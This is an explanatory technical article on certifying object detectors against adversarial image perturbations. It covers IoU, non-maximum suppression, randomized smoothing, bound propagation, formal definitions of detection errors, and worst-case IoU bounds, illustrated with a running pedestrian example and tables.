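# Robustness certificates for object detectors

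## How a detector turns an image into boxes and what a certificate promises

An object detector takes an image and returns a rectangular box around each object it finds, along with a class such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a score. An image classifier has the simpler job of giving the whole image a single label. Driverless cars, robots, surveillance cameras and medical imaging systems rely on detectors, and most current detectors are neural networks. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network miss an object in plain view. A robustness certificate is a proven statement that no change within a stated limit can cause a stated error on a given image.

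Certificates for classifiers came first. In *Detection as Regression* (2020), Chiang, Kumar and colleagues extended the idea to detectors and presented their method as the first certified defence for object detection. The extension required new mathematics because of how a detector produces its list of boxes.

### From candidate boxes to final boxes

As a running example, take a street photograph with one pedestrian in it. A human annotator has drawn a box of 100 by 100 pixels around the person. This is the ground-truth box, the answer against which the detector's boxes count as right or wrong. (People are taller than they are wide, but a square keeps the arithmetic short.)

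The network first produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. In YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a widely used family of fast detectors, the number of candidates depends on the size of the input image, not on what it shows. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, write each candidate as a row of numbers: the coordinates of the box's centre, its width and height, a confidence score, and a probability for each class. The box is assigned the class with the highest probability. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a scaled-down YOLO network used to test verification tools. It divides an image of only 52 by 52 pixels into 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, which gives 845 candidates and 21,125 output numbers.

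YOLO locates and classifies objects in one pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. Some detectors give each candidate box an objectness score, an estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object, and others use a combined confidence score. Many predict a box as an offset from one of a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, then convert the offset into coordinates with a formula.

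Suppose three candidates matter in the photograph. Box A is the right size for the pedestrian but sits 10 pixels too far right, and it scores 0.80. Box B is also the right size but sits 40 pixels too far right, and it scores 0.75. Box C covers a lamp post and scores 0.20. The detector discards every candidate that scores below its confidence threshold. *AdROD* (2026), a paper on detectors for autonomous driving, uses a threshold of 0.3, a common setting in the literature. At that threshold, the detector discards Box C.

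That leaves two boxes for one person. To remove the duplicate, the detector has to measure how much the boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Box A and the ground-truth box share a region 90 pixels wide and 100 pixels high, or 9,000 square pixels. Each box has an area of 10,000, so together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 11,000, and their IoU is 9,000/11,000, or about 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.43 for box B and the ground-truth box, and 0.54 for boxes A and B.

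Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the highest-scoring candidate, deletes every other candidate that overlaps it by more than a set IoU, and repeats this with the remaining candidates. With the limit of 0.4 that *AdROD* uses, NMS keeps box A and deletes box B, so the final list holds one box. In the version that Liu and colleagues analyse, a box can delete only boxes of its own class, so a pedestrian's box does not delete the box around the bicycle beside her. NMS often removes most of the candidates. In a face-detection exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 detections pass the score threshold and suppression leaves two, one exactly on the centre of a face and the other within a couple of pixels.

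### Overlap and average precision

IoU is also used, with a separate threshold, to decide whether a final box counts as correct. The usual minimum is an IoU of 0.5 with the ground-truth box, and box A is well above it. If a box of the right size shifts sideways by d pixels, its IoU with the pedestrian's box is (100 − d)/(100 + d), which falls to 0.5 when d is about 33. A diagonal shift lowers the IoU more, and moving the box 10 pixels right and 10 pixels down reduces it to 8,100/11,900, or 0.68.

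Small objects tolerate far less drift. If the pedestrian stood further away, in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, a sideways drift of 10 pixels would cut the IoU to 0.33 and the detection would fail. Much detection research reports its scores on COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs. COCO classes an object as small up to an area of 32 by 32 pixels and as large above 96 by 96 (*Empirical Upper Bound in Object Detection and More*, 2019), so the pedestrian in the running example only just counts as large. According to the survey *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018), 41% of the objects in COCO are small and 24% are large. A proven limit on pixel drift that guarantees detection in the running example may therefore guarantee very little for many objects in an ordinary benchmark.

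Two ratios summarise a detector's performance over many images. Precision is the share of its final boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. A higher confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, because it keeps only the highest-scoring boxes. Average precision (AP) combines the two ratios over all thresholds. For example, a detector might return five boxes for a set of images containing four pedestrians, and in order of falling score these might be correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. After four, both are 0.75. The fifth box is wrong, so recall stays at 0.75 and the fourth pedestrian is missed. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the COCO procedure, which takes the best precision at or above each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1 and averages the results.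 In this example, AP is about 0.69.

COCO's main figure averages AP over classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. It is much stricter than AP at 0.5 alone, which Chiang and colleagues report for their certified detectors, so the two are not directly comparable. The recent YOLO27 models score 42.3 to 60.4 on the stricter measure at the standard image size, according to the survey *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025, revised September 2026). Most work on certificates concerns older networks. Chiang and colleagues started from a YOLOv3 detector that scored 48.66% AP at 0.5 before they added any protection.

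### Perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that an attacker has chosen to make a network fail. It is often too slight for a person to notice. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) shows an example for a detector that locates airport runways. The predicted box has an IoU of 0.89 with the true runway on the original photograph, but only 0.11 on the perturbed copy. Researchers have also fooled detectors in the physical world with stickers on objects, semi-transparent overlays, and printed clothing that hides its wearer.

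A certificate needs a precise limit on how much the image can change. The image is treated as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is a list of the amounts added to each. The l2 norm of δ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the ordinary length of a vector. The l-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. An l2 limit restricts the total size of the change but lets the attacker distribute it across the pixel values in any way, whereas an l-infinity limit caps the change to each pixel value separately and allows all of them to change by that much at once.

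A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm and the size of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which has about 1.2 million values, the same perturbation changes each value by less than a quarter of a brightness step. An l-infinity radius of 1/255 allows a full step in every value, so on that image it permits perturbations with an l2 norm of up to 4.3.

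A certificate's perturbation set contains all the changed versions of one image that the certificate covers. The set need not be defined by a norm, and Brückner and colleagues also mention changes in brightness and blur. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, so a certificate for small l2 or l-infinity changes generally does not cover it.

### What a classifier certificate guarantees

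A classifier computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its certificate guarantees that the correct class keeps the highest score under every perturbation in the set. The scores may change by any amount that leaves the correct class highest. There are two standard ways to prove this guarantee.

Randomized smoothing works by majority vote. Take a trained classifier, add random Gaussian noise of strength σ to many copies of the image, classify each copy, and output the most frequent class. The vote is a new classifier in its own right. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the winning class has probability at least p₁ under the noise and every other class has probability at most p₂, the vote cannot change for any perturbation with an l2 norm below

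R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. If the vote is 99% to 1%, it grows to 1.16.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that fits the observed vote. Moving the image by δ moves its cloud of noisy copies by δ too, but the old and new clouds still largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues show that, among two-class classifiers with the same observed vote, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its winning share falls from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the l2 norm, and reaches one half when ‖δ‖ = σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The proof doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it applies to networks of any size.

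Smoothing reduces accuracy. Nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling, and the result holds only with a stated, very high confidence. On ImageNet, a standard set of full-size photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified at an l2 radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier that got 67% right without an attack. At a radius of 2.0, they certified 19%.

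Bound propagation calculates the range of values that each neuron in an unmodified classifier can take. If one input to a neuron lies between 0.4 and 0.6, another lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the neuron computes twice the first minus the second, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a guaranteed range for every class score. The certificate holds when the lowest possible score of the correct class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class. Plain intervals ignore how quantities depend on one another. For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, they give a − a a range of −0.2 to 0.2, although it is always 0. Better methods preserve more of these dependencies by using bounds that are linear formulas in the input, and they split the problem into smaller cases when the ranges are still too wide.

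A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it decides every case given enough time. Fast interval methods are sound but may not reach a verdict on a safe image. The splitting can make them complete, but it takes more time. Ladner and colleagues report that the best performers at the 2026 competition of verification tools combined linear bound propagation with such splitting. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the best of the models they list classifies 66.04% of test images correctly with a proof for every l-infinity change up to 2/255, against 83.54% without any proof. At 8/255 the certified figure is 35.49%. In 60,000 checks across six models, the winning tool reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994. Those images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. For a YOLO network with an input of 640 by 640, Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic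 bound propagation may need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory.

### Why detectors need a different certificate

Box coordinates also make certification difficult because they are real numbers. Almost any perturbation moves the left edge of the pedestrian's box by some fraction of a pixel, so a guarantee that the output stays the same would fail even when the change is harmless. It is more useful to know how far each edge can move and whether the box still covers the person. A majority vote cannot determine this, since hardly any two noisy copies will produce exactly the same coordinate. Chiang and colleagues replaced the vote with the median and bounded its movement using other percentiles of the noisy outputs.

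The list also varies in length and order. A ten-class classifier always returns ten scores in the same order, so the third score on one noisy copy corresponds to the third score on another. A detector might return a pedestrian and a car on the first copy, then the car, a nonexistent dog and the pedestrian on the second. Comparing the first entries would mix the pedestrian's coordinates with the car's. Computing meaningful statistics therefore requires first deciding which box on one copy corresponds to which box on the next.

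Suppression creates the most awkward problem, because whether a box survives depends on the other boxes. In the earlier example, boxes A and B have scores of 0.80 and 0.75. If a perturbation raises B's score to 0.82 and changes nothing else, NMS keeps B and deletes A, because the two overlap with an IoU of 0.54. B has an IoU of only 0.43 with the ground-truth box, below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the detector has missed the pedestrian. A proof that A's coordinates and score are stable would still be true, but it would not rule out this error.

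The boxes of real objects that are close together can suppress each other in the same way. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026), a paper on detection with roadside laser scanners, traces most of one system's poor results to this. People standing less than a metre apart had boxes that overlapped by more than the suppression limit of 0.3, so the detector deleted real pedestrians as duplicates. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians alone lifted the system's mean average precision from 0.0751 to 0.4295. With suppression switched off entirely, it fell to 0.0376. No attacker was involved, but the figures give an idea of how much a detector's output depends on suppression.

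Some recent detectors do without non-maximum suppression (NMS). Sapkota and Karkee report that YOLO26 supports detection without it and that the two larger YOLO27 models predict the final set of boxes directly. This removes the explicit rule for deleting boxes, but the boxes still have real-valued coordinates and their number can still change. These models are also harder to verify because several newer YOLO variants use attention layers, which Brückner and colleagues list among the components that remain highly challenging for current verifiers.

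### Three kinds of guarantee and two meanings of "certify"

Published guarantees for detectors differ in what they cover. Some prove that the base detector, the ordinary trained network, never makes the stated error for any perturbation in the set. Others certify a smoothed detector, a new detector whose output is a statistic, such as the median, of the base detector's outputs on many noisy copies of the image. These certificates do not apply to the base detector. A sampled guarantee, also called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, establishes with stated confidence that at least a given share of randomly drawn perturbations cause no error in the base detector.

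Brückner and colleagues prove guarantees for original networks on images with a single object. Chiang and colleagues certify smoothed detectors, and Liu and colleagues give sampled guarantees for YOLO networks of practical size. The difference between a proof and a sampled guarantee matters most when someone is trying to cause the error. If 99% of random perturbations are harmless, random sensor noise in a camera will rarely cause an error, but an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

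Here, "certify" means to prove mathematically that one network has one property on one image. Public authorities use the same word for approving an aircraft or a vehicle for service. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, the aviation supplier Collins Aerospace explains how the two connect. To win approval from certification authorities, makers of safety-critical aircraft functions that use machine learning must apply high-assurance design and verification methods, and assessing the trained network's robustness is one step towards that. *VerifIoU* (2024), which applies bound propagation to runway detection, likewise presents formal methods as a contribution to certification in general. It leaves open at what distance from the runway the detector's box should be stable and how much overlap is enough. Engineers and regulators would have to settle both before a proof about the network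 could support an approval.

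## Stating which detection error must not occur

A certificate proves one statement about one image, and someone has to write that statement before any tool can prove it. For a classifier, the statement is nearly always that the correct class keeps the highest score. A detector can fail in several ways, and a proof that rules out one may not rule out the others. According to *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of an industrial system that looks for wildfires in infrared images, defining the properties to verify is a central challenge in applying formal verification to learned systems.

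### The errors in words

In the street photograph, one pedestrian occupies a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the IoU threshold is 0.5. She has disappeared if no final box labelled "pedestrian" overlaps her enough. A box in the right place but labelled "bicycle" has the wrong class. A box labelled "pedestrian" is poorly localised if it overlaps her, but too little, like box B with its IoU of 0.43. A false appearance is a final box that matches no real object, such as one around the lamp post. Duplicates are two final boxes that match the same person.

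Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a widely applicable toolbox for diagnosing detectors, sort errors into six types using two thresholds. An IoU of at least 0.5 means that a box is in the right place, and an IoU below 0.1 with every object means that it lies on background. The types are:

- classification error: right place, wrong class;
- localisation error: right class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5;
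- both at once: wrong class, IoU between 0.1 and 0.5;
- duplicate: right place and class, but another box has already matched the object;
- background error: a box on background;
- missed object: an undetected object that no classification or localisation error accounts for.

Bolya and colleagues want to explain a detector's average precision, so they correct one type of error at a time and measure how far the score rises. That purpose shapes their last definition, under which they record a localisation error and no missed object if box B is the only final box. But a car that has to brake for the pedestrian has no usable box, so a certificate against disappearance should count this as a failure.

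The error types also do not show which part of the detector went wrong. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), a study of why detectors miss objects, traces most of TIDE's localisation errors to the component that classifies boxes. This can happen when one box displaces another, as in the earlier example, where box B displaced box A and the output became poorly localised although no box had moved.

### The errors as formulas

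Let S be the perturbation set, x′ any image in it, and D(x′) the list of final boxes the detector returns for x′. Let g be a ground-truth box, G the set of all ground-truth boxes in the image, and τ the IoU threshold. The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". Liu and colleagues define three errors on the final boxes, and a certificate has to prove that the error never happens. For disappearance of the object in g, that means:

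∀x′ ∈ S ∃b ∈ D(x′): class(b) = class(g) and IoU(b, g) ≥ τ.

The box b may be a different one for each x′, and an empty list violates the condition. For class misidentification:

∀x′ ∈ S ∀b ∈ D(x′) ∀g ∈ G: class(b) = class(g) or IoU(b, g) < τ.

For false appearance:

∀x′ ∈ S ∀b ∈ D(x′) ∃g ∈ G: IoU(b, g) ≥ τ.

The same notation can express the remaining two errors. For an image with a single object in g, excluding poor localisation means:

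∀x′ ∈ S ∀b ∈ D(x′): class(b) ≠ class(g) or IoU(b, g) ≥ τ or IoU(b, g) < 0.1.

Excluding duplicates means that, for every x′, at most one box in D(x′) has the same class as g and an IoU of at least τ with g.

An empty list of detections satisfies all of these conditions except the first, so a detector that never reports anything would have perfect certificates against false appearance and wrong class. The first condition allows any number of extra boxes, so a car with that certificate alone might brake for pedestrians who do not exist. Correct boxes can also violate the condition on class misidentification when real objects overlap heavily. If the ground-truth boxes of a motorcycle and its rider have an IoU above τ, the rider's correct box violates the condition because it overlaps the motorcycle and has a different class.

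*Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines errors differently, as misdetection, misclassification and overdetection. Its definition of misdetection ignores class, its misclassification includes every misdetection, and its overdetection includes boxes with the wrong label. The paper also compares the number of final boxes with the number of real objects. The table applies the three sets of definitions to the single pedestrian, with τ at 0.5.

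| Final boxes | Liu and colleagues | Elboher and colleagues | Bolya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Disappearance | Misdetection, misclassification | Missed object |
| Box A, labelled "bicycle" | Disappearance, class misidentification | Misclassification, overdetection | Classification error |
| Box B only | Disappearance, false appearance | All three | Localisation error |
| Box A and a box on the lamp post | False appearance | Overdetection | Background error |
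| Two boxes, on her left 70% and right 70% | None | Overdetection | Duplicate |

The two boxes in the last row each have an IoU of 0.7 with the pedestrian but only 0.4 with each other, so suppression at the 0.45 limit that Liu and colleagues use would keep both. Only a condition on the number of boxes, or a rule that matches each object to one box, detects the error.

### One object or the whole image

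Liu and colleagues define disappearance separately for each object. Their results therefore show which object is at risk, and missing a tiny figure in the distance does not affect the result for a pedestrian at the kerb. A requirement that no object in the image disappears is much harder to satisfy. Liu and colleagues tested the detector YOLO11x with a million random perturbations per object, changing each pixel value by up to 1/255, and 390 of 527 objects (74%) kept a correct box throughout. Their test images hold about five objects each, and if objects failed independently, only about 22% of images with five objects would keep all five.

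Separate proofs for each object combine into a proof for all of them, because each holds for every image in S. Guarantees based on sampling weaken when combined. If each of five objects is detected under 98% of random perturbations, at least one of them may be missed under up to 10%.

Proofs that cover every object individually can still miss an error. Suppose two people's boxes are offset horizontally by 20 pixels. One final box halfway between them has an IoU of 0.82 with each, so it satisfies the disappearance condition for both, even though the detector has reported only one person. The count used by Elboher and colleagues reveals this error unless a false box elsewhere brings the total back to two. A one-to-one matching reveals it in either case.

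In their experiments, Elboher and colleagues assume exactly one real object and exactly one predicted box, so the count is always right and overdetection becomes the same condition as misdetection. This simplification makes the problem tractable for existing tools, but it excludes errors that involve extra boxes.

Brückner and colleagues start from a stricter definition. The detector must return exactly as many boxes as there are objects, and each object must have a box of the right class with a sufficient class score and IoU. For images with one object, they keep only the highest-scoring box. They argue that this loses no generality because any reasonable suppression step keeps the top box, so if the full output is correct, the top box alone is correct too. They acknowledge that the reverse does not hold, since a full output with one right box and one wrong box becomes correct when the wrong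 one is dropped. Their proofs therefore apply to a detector that reports a single box, and do not show that the same network with ordinary suppression would return no extra boxes.

### The true box or the original prediction

All the definitions so far compare the detector's boxes with a ground-truth box. Another option is to compare them with the box the detector gave on the unperturbed image. This needs no human annotation, so it also works on images from a vehicle in service, and it separates robustness from ordinary accuracy. However, a detector that boxes the wrong thing can still be certified if it does so consistently under perturbation.

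Comparing the perturbed output with the original prediction can give a different result from comparing it with the ground truth, even when the original prediction is good. Suppose a perturbation replaces box A with box B, and the IoU threshold is 0.5. Box B passes against the original prediction, with an IoU of 0.54, but fails against the ground truth, with an IoU of 0.43.

One guarantee can be converted into the other because 1 − IoU is a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The distance between two boxes is therefore at most the sum of their distances to a third. Box A has an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian's true box, so the distance between them is 0.18. If the perturbed box keeps an IoU of at least 0.7 with A, it is at most 0.3 from A and 0.48 from the true box, so its IoU with the true box is at least 0.52. With a threshold of 0.5 against A, the same calculation guarantees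 an IoU of only 0.32 with the true box. A certificate that uses the original prediction therefore needs a stricter threshold to protect the object itself.

### Raw candidates or final boxes

Existing verifiers handle simple conditions on a network's raw outputs much more easily than they handle suppression, so some properties refer to candidate boxes. *ROSAR* (Aubard, Antal and colleagues, 2024) defines two such properties for a YOLOX network that finds harbour walls in sonar images from an underwater vehicle. In the first, each pixel value may rise or fall by a fraction ε of itself. In the second, chosen horizontal lines may darken to as little as a fraction ε of their original values while the rest of the image stays the same. The dark lines imitate the data lost when rough water lifted the sonar out of the sea.

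Both properties require one candidate to keep an objectness score above a threshold and still score highest for the correct class. Neither constrains IoU, so the box could move off the wall without violating either. Aubard and colleagues tested the properties with attacks that searched for a violation for up to two minutes. They treated a property as satisfied if the attacks found none, but they note that this is not a formal guarantee.

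A property of this kind and a property about final boxes are different, and neither implies the other. Even if the first holds, the detector may fail, because suppression can remove a candidate that kept its score in favour of a neighbour. The first can also fail while the detector still finds the wall, because an equally good neighbour can replace a candidate whose score drops below the threshold.

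Allowing any candidate to count removes the second problem but makes the statement very weak. In the YOLO benchmark of *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the property holds if at least one raw candidate still predicts the same object above a threshold, even if suppression later removes that candidate.

A property can also be too strong. The standard definition of local robustness, which Aubard and colleagues quote before giving their own, requires that the network's whole output change by at most a fixed amount δ. That output includes many candidate boxes that the confidence threshold would discard, and if δ is zero, even harmless changes violate the property. Requiring an exact number of boxes can also be too strict. If the annotator missed a second pedestrian and a slight brightening makes the detector find him, the count no longer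 matches the annotation and the certificate fails, even though the output has improved.

### How much overlap is enough

Suppose the final box covers only the left half of the pedestrian. The shared area is 5,000 square pixels and the two boxes together cover 10,000, so the IoU is exactly 0.5. Liu and colleagues count an IoU equal to the threshold as a detection, so by their definition the detector has found her. Elboher and colleagues require an IoU above the threshold, so by their definition this box does not count, but a box one pixel wider does.

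A box twice her width that contains all of her also has an IoU of 0.5, although it is far less dangerous than the first box for a car deciding where it can safely drive. An IoU threshold does guarantee some coverage. The combined area is never smaller than the true box, so an IoU of at least τ means that the detected box contains at least a share τ of the true one. At τ = 0.5, up to half of the pedestrian may lie outside the detected box. If an application needs 90% of her inside the box, its engineers could require that directly and limit the box's size.

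An IoU threshold of 0.5 is common practice because it makes results comparable with ordinary detection scores and leaves room for imprecise annotation. A threshold of 0.7 rejects a box that covers only half the pedestrian and reduces the permitted sideways drift from 33 pixels to about 17. It also limits duplicates. With a suppression limit of 0.45, two boxes of the same class that each have an IoU of at least 0.73 with the pedestrian must overlap each other enough for suppression to delete one.

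A higher threshold results in fewer certificates. In the test of YOLO11x described above, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the number of objects that kept a correct box from 390 to 348. For a pedestrian in a box of 20 by 20 pixels, a threshold of 0.7 allows a sideways drift of only 3.5 pixels.

Which error must not occur depends on what the box is for. Bolya and colleagues contrast tumour detection, where a doctor can correct the outline by hand but has to know that the tumour exists, with robotic grasping, where a slight error in position can make the robot fumble.

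### Which changes the statement covers

Every formula above begins with "for every x′ in S", so the choice of S matters as much as the choice of error. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024), the Airbus and ONERA work on runway detection that also appeared as *VerifIoU*, uses three sets, defined by white noise, brightness and contrast. White noise may change each pixel value separately by up to ε. A brightness change adds the same amount to every value, and a contrast change multiplies every value by the same factor. Pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.3 and 0.9 after a brightness shift of 0.1, but 0.22 and 0.88 after a 10% increase in contrast.

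Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested runway images of 256 by 256 pixels. White noise can alter 196,608 values in each image separately, whereas a brightness shift is set by a single value. Every brightness shift of up to ε is also a case of white noise of size ε, so a proof for the noise covers the shift, but not the other way round. Larger changes can be certified when the set of allowed changes is narrower. The same method certified 27.8% of runway boxes for white noise of 0.0008 and 66.7% for brightness shifts ten times as large.

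Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. Brückner and colleagues certify runway detectors against motion blur over five pixels in a fixed direction. At the highest strength they tested, their larger YOLOv3 model remained correct on 49 of 50 images under horizontal blur, on 12 under brightness changes and on none under contrast changes. A strength of 1.0 means something different for each kind of change, so these figures cannot be used to rank the changes by danger. Separate certificates for brightness and contrast do not cover images in which both change together, as they do at dusk. *veriFIRE* considers blur spread and blur intensity together, and requires the wildfire detector's output to stay above its detection threshold for every combination of the two that a specified range of conditions can produce.

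The statement should also say whether the perturbation moves the true box, g. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues assume that it doesn't, which holds for noise and lighting. If the camera tilts, the runway moves in the image, and g has to move with it. A sampled guarantee replaces "for every x′" with "for at least a given share of x′", so the statement must also give the sampling distribution. Liu and colleagues mostly draw each pixel's change uniformly from the permitted range.

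Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues leave open the distance and threshold at which a detection should be stable, but their experiments bear on the question. They followed one landing approach under brightness shifts of up to 0.002 and found that the detector became unstable when the aircraft was too far away. In one image the guaranteed IoU fell to 0.34. This is partly because the runway looks smaller from farther away. The runways in their test images cover between 70 and 706 pixels. If the boxes were square, a three-pixel sideways drift would reduce the IoU to 0.47 for the smallest and 0.80 for the largest. A single threshold for the whole approach therefore requires far more precision at long range, where the pilot also has more time to correct an error.

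One way to choose the threshold is to consider the next stage of the landing system, where a second network receives the part of the image around the detected box and locates the runway's four corners. A box that covers only half the runway can have an IoU of 0.5, but a crop based on it could cut off two of the corners.

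## Bounding the overlap between a shifting box and the true object

For a given network and perturbation set, a bound-propagation tool gives lower and upper bounds on each of a box's four coordinates, but not on its IoU. Suppose the detector's box for the pedestrian matches her 100-pixel ground-truth box exactly on the original photograph, and the tool proves that each side can move by at most 10 pixels. Measured from the left side of her true box, the left edge then lies between −10 and 10 and the right edge between 90 and 110. The top and bottom edges have the same margins. The worst-case IoU is the lowest IoU with the ground-truth box among the infinitely many boxes that fit these ranges. If it reaches the threshold, the detector's box overlaps the true box enough under every perturbation in the set.

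Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues use an existing tool to bound the box's coordinates, then turn those ranges into bounds on IoU in a separate step. Most verifiers work with linear formulas, whereas IoU involves maxima, minima, products and a division. Elboher and colleagues instead add the IoU calculation to the network as extra layers, so that an ordinary verifier can process both together. Brückner and colleagues criticise that approach for its loose bounds on the maximum, minimum and division steps.

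### Why 16 boxes are enough

If the box overlaps the pedestrian and only its right edge moves, IoU is highest when that edge is at its true position, 100. Moving the edge outwards towards 100 covers more of her, and IoU rises. Moving it past 100 adds only background, so the combined area grows, the shared area stays the same and IoU falls. With the other edges in their true places, IoU is 0.90 when the right edge is at 90, 1 at 100 and 0.91 at 110. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues calculate derivatives that show the same pattern for every edge, wherever the other three are.

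IoU therefore has a single peak in each coordinate, so its lowest value over any range is at one end of that range. Starting from any box within the ranges, we can move each edge in turn to whichever end of its range gives the lower IoU. No move raises the IoU, so one of the 2⁴ = 16 boxes with every edge at an end of its range has the lowest IoU. In the example, these 16 boxes have six different combinations of areas.

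| Box | How many of the 16 | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 by 80, centred | 1 | 6,400 | 10,000 | 0.64 |
| 80 in one direction, shifted by 10 in the other | 4 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 0.67 |
| 100 by 100, shifted by 10 in both directions | 4 | 8,100 | 11,900 | 0.68 |
| 80 in one direction, 120 in the other | 2 | 8,000 | 11,600 | 0.69 |
| 120 in one direction, shifted by 10 in the other | 4 | 9,000 | 13,000 | 0.69 |
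| 120 by 120, centred | 1 | 10,000 | 14,400 | 0.69 |

The worst case is the shrunken box, with an IoU of 0.64. That is enough for a threshold of 0.5 but not for 0.7.

A different starting box can have a different worst corner. Box A sits 10 pixels too far right. If each of its edges can move by 10 pixels, the lowest IoU is 0.55, for a box that is 20 pixels too far right and 10 pixels short at both top and bottom. A program that tested only the smallest possible box would return 0.64. Testing only the box with every coordinate at its minimum and the box with every coordinate at its maximum can also miss the worst case. In the first example, both are diagonal shifts with an IoU of 0.68, which is higher than the true minimum.

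The corner rule needs one exception. If the rightmost position of the left edge reaches the leftmost position of the right edge, the ranges include a box with no width, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues set the worst-case IoU to zero. They do the same when the top and bottom edges can meet. Without this check, a program could multiply a negative width by a negative height and get a positive area for a box that cannot exist.

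The highest possible IoU is easier to find, because it comes from placing each edge as close to its true position as its range allows. If that box's IoU is below the threshold, no box in the ranges can pass. Brückner and colleagues use this upper bound to show, without testing individual images, that a detector is not robust.

### The cost of bounding each operation separately

*VerifIoU*, which Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues presented at the Digital Avionics Systems Conference in 2025, compares the exact calculation with a simpler one. The simpler method applies interval arithmetic to each operation in the IoU formula. For the pedestrian, the predicted box has an area between 6,400 and 14,400 and shares between 6,400 and 10,000 of it with her true box. The combined area is the true area plus the predicted area minus the shared area, so its upper bound is 10,000 + 14,400 − 6,400 = 18,000.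 Dividing the smallest shared area by the largest combined area gives 6,400/18,000, or about 0.36. The box therefore fails the 0.5 threshold, even though every box in the ranges has an IoU of at least 0.64.

The figure of 18,000 would require a box that has an area of 14,400 but shares only 6,400 with the pedestrian. No such box exists, since a 120 by 120 box within these ranges contains her and so shares 10,000. The same weakness produced the range of −0.2 to 0.2 for a − a in the earlier example. The naive upper bound on IoU is 10,000/6,400, or 1.56, even though IoU can never exceed 1. Both bounds are sound, but they are too loose to be much use.

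With the same coordinate ranges, the exact method certified 97.2% of runway boxes against white noise of 0.0004, compared with 25.0% for the naive method. The exact calculation takes longer, but Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues found its running time negligible compared with the time needed to bound the coordinates, so there is little reason to use the naive method for a network that outputs corner coordinates.

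Liu and colleagues solve a similar minimisation problem with Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser. Their problem also includes confidence scores and the overlap between candidate boxes, so checking 16 corners would not be enough.

### Small and distant objects

For a square object with sides of s pixels and a prediction that starts out perfect, the worst case is always the shrunken box. If each edge can move by d pixels, the worst-case IoU is

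(1 − 2d/s)²,

and it is zero once d reaches half of s. Only the ratio of d to s matters. A movement of 10 pixels per edge leaves the 100-pixel pedestrian with an IoU of 0.64. The same movement reduces a 40-pixel object to a box of 20 by 20, with an IoU of 400/1,600, or 0.25.

| Object's side (pixels) | Worst-case IoU if each edge moves 10 pixels | Movement allowed at IoU 0.5, exact | Movement allowed at IoU 0.5, naive | Movement allowed at IoU 0.7, exact |
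|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 14.6 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 5.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) derives a similar rule in one dimension. If the true interval runs from 0 to x and the predicted one from 0 to a smaller x₁, an error of up to ε in x₁ can reduce the IoU to (x₁ − ε)/x. Each pixel of error can lower the IoU by 1/x, so an error that barely matters for a large object can matter a lot for a small one.

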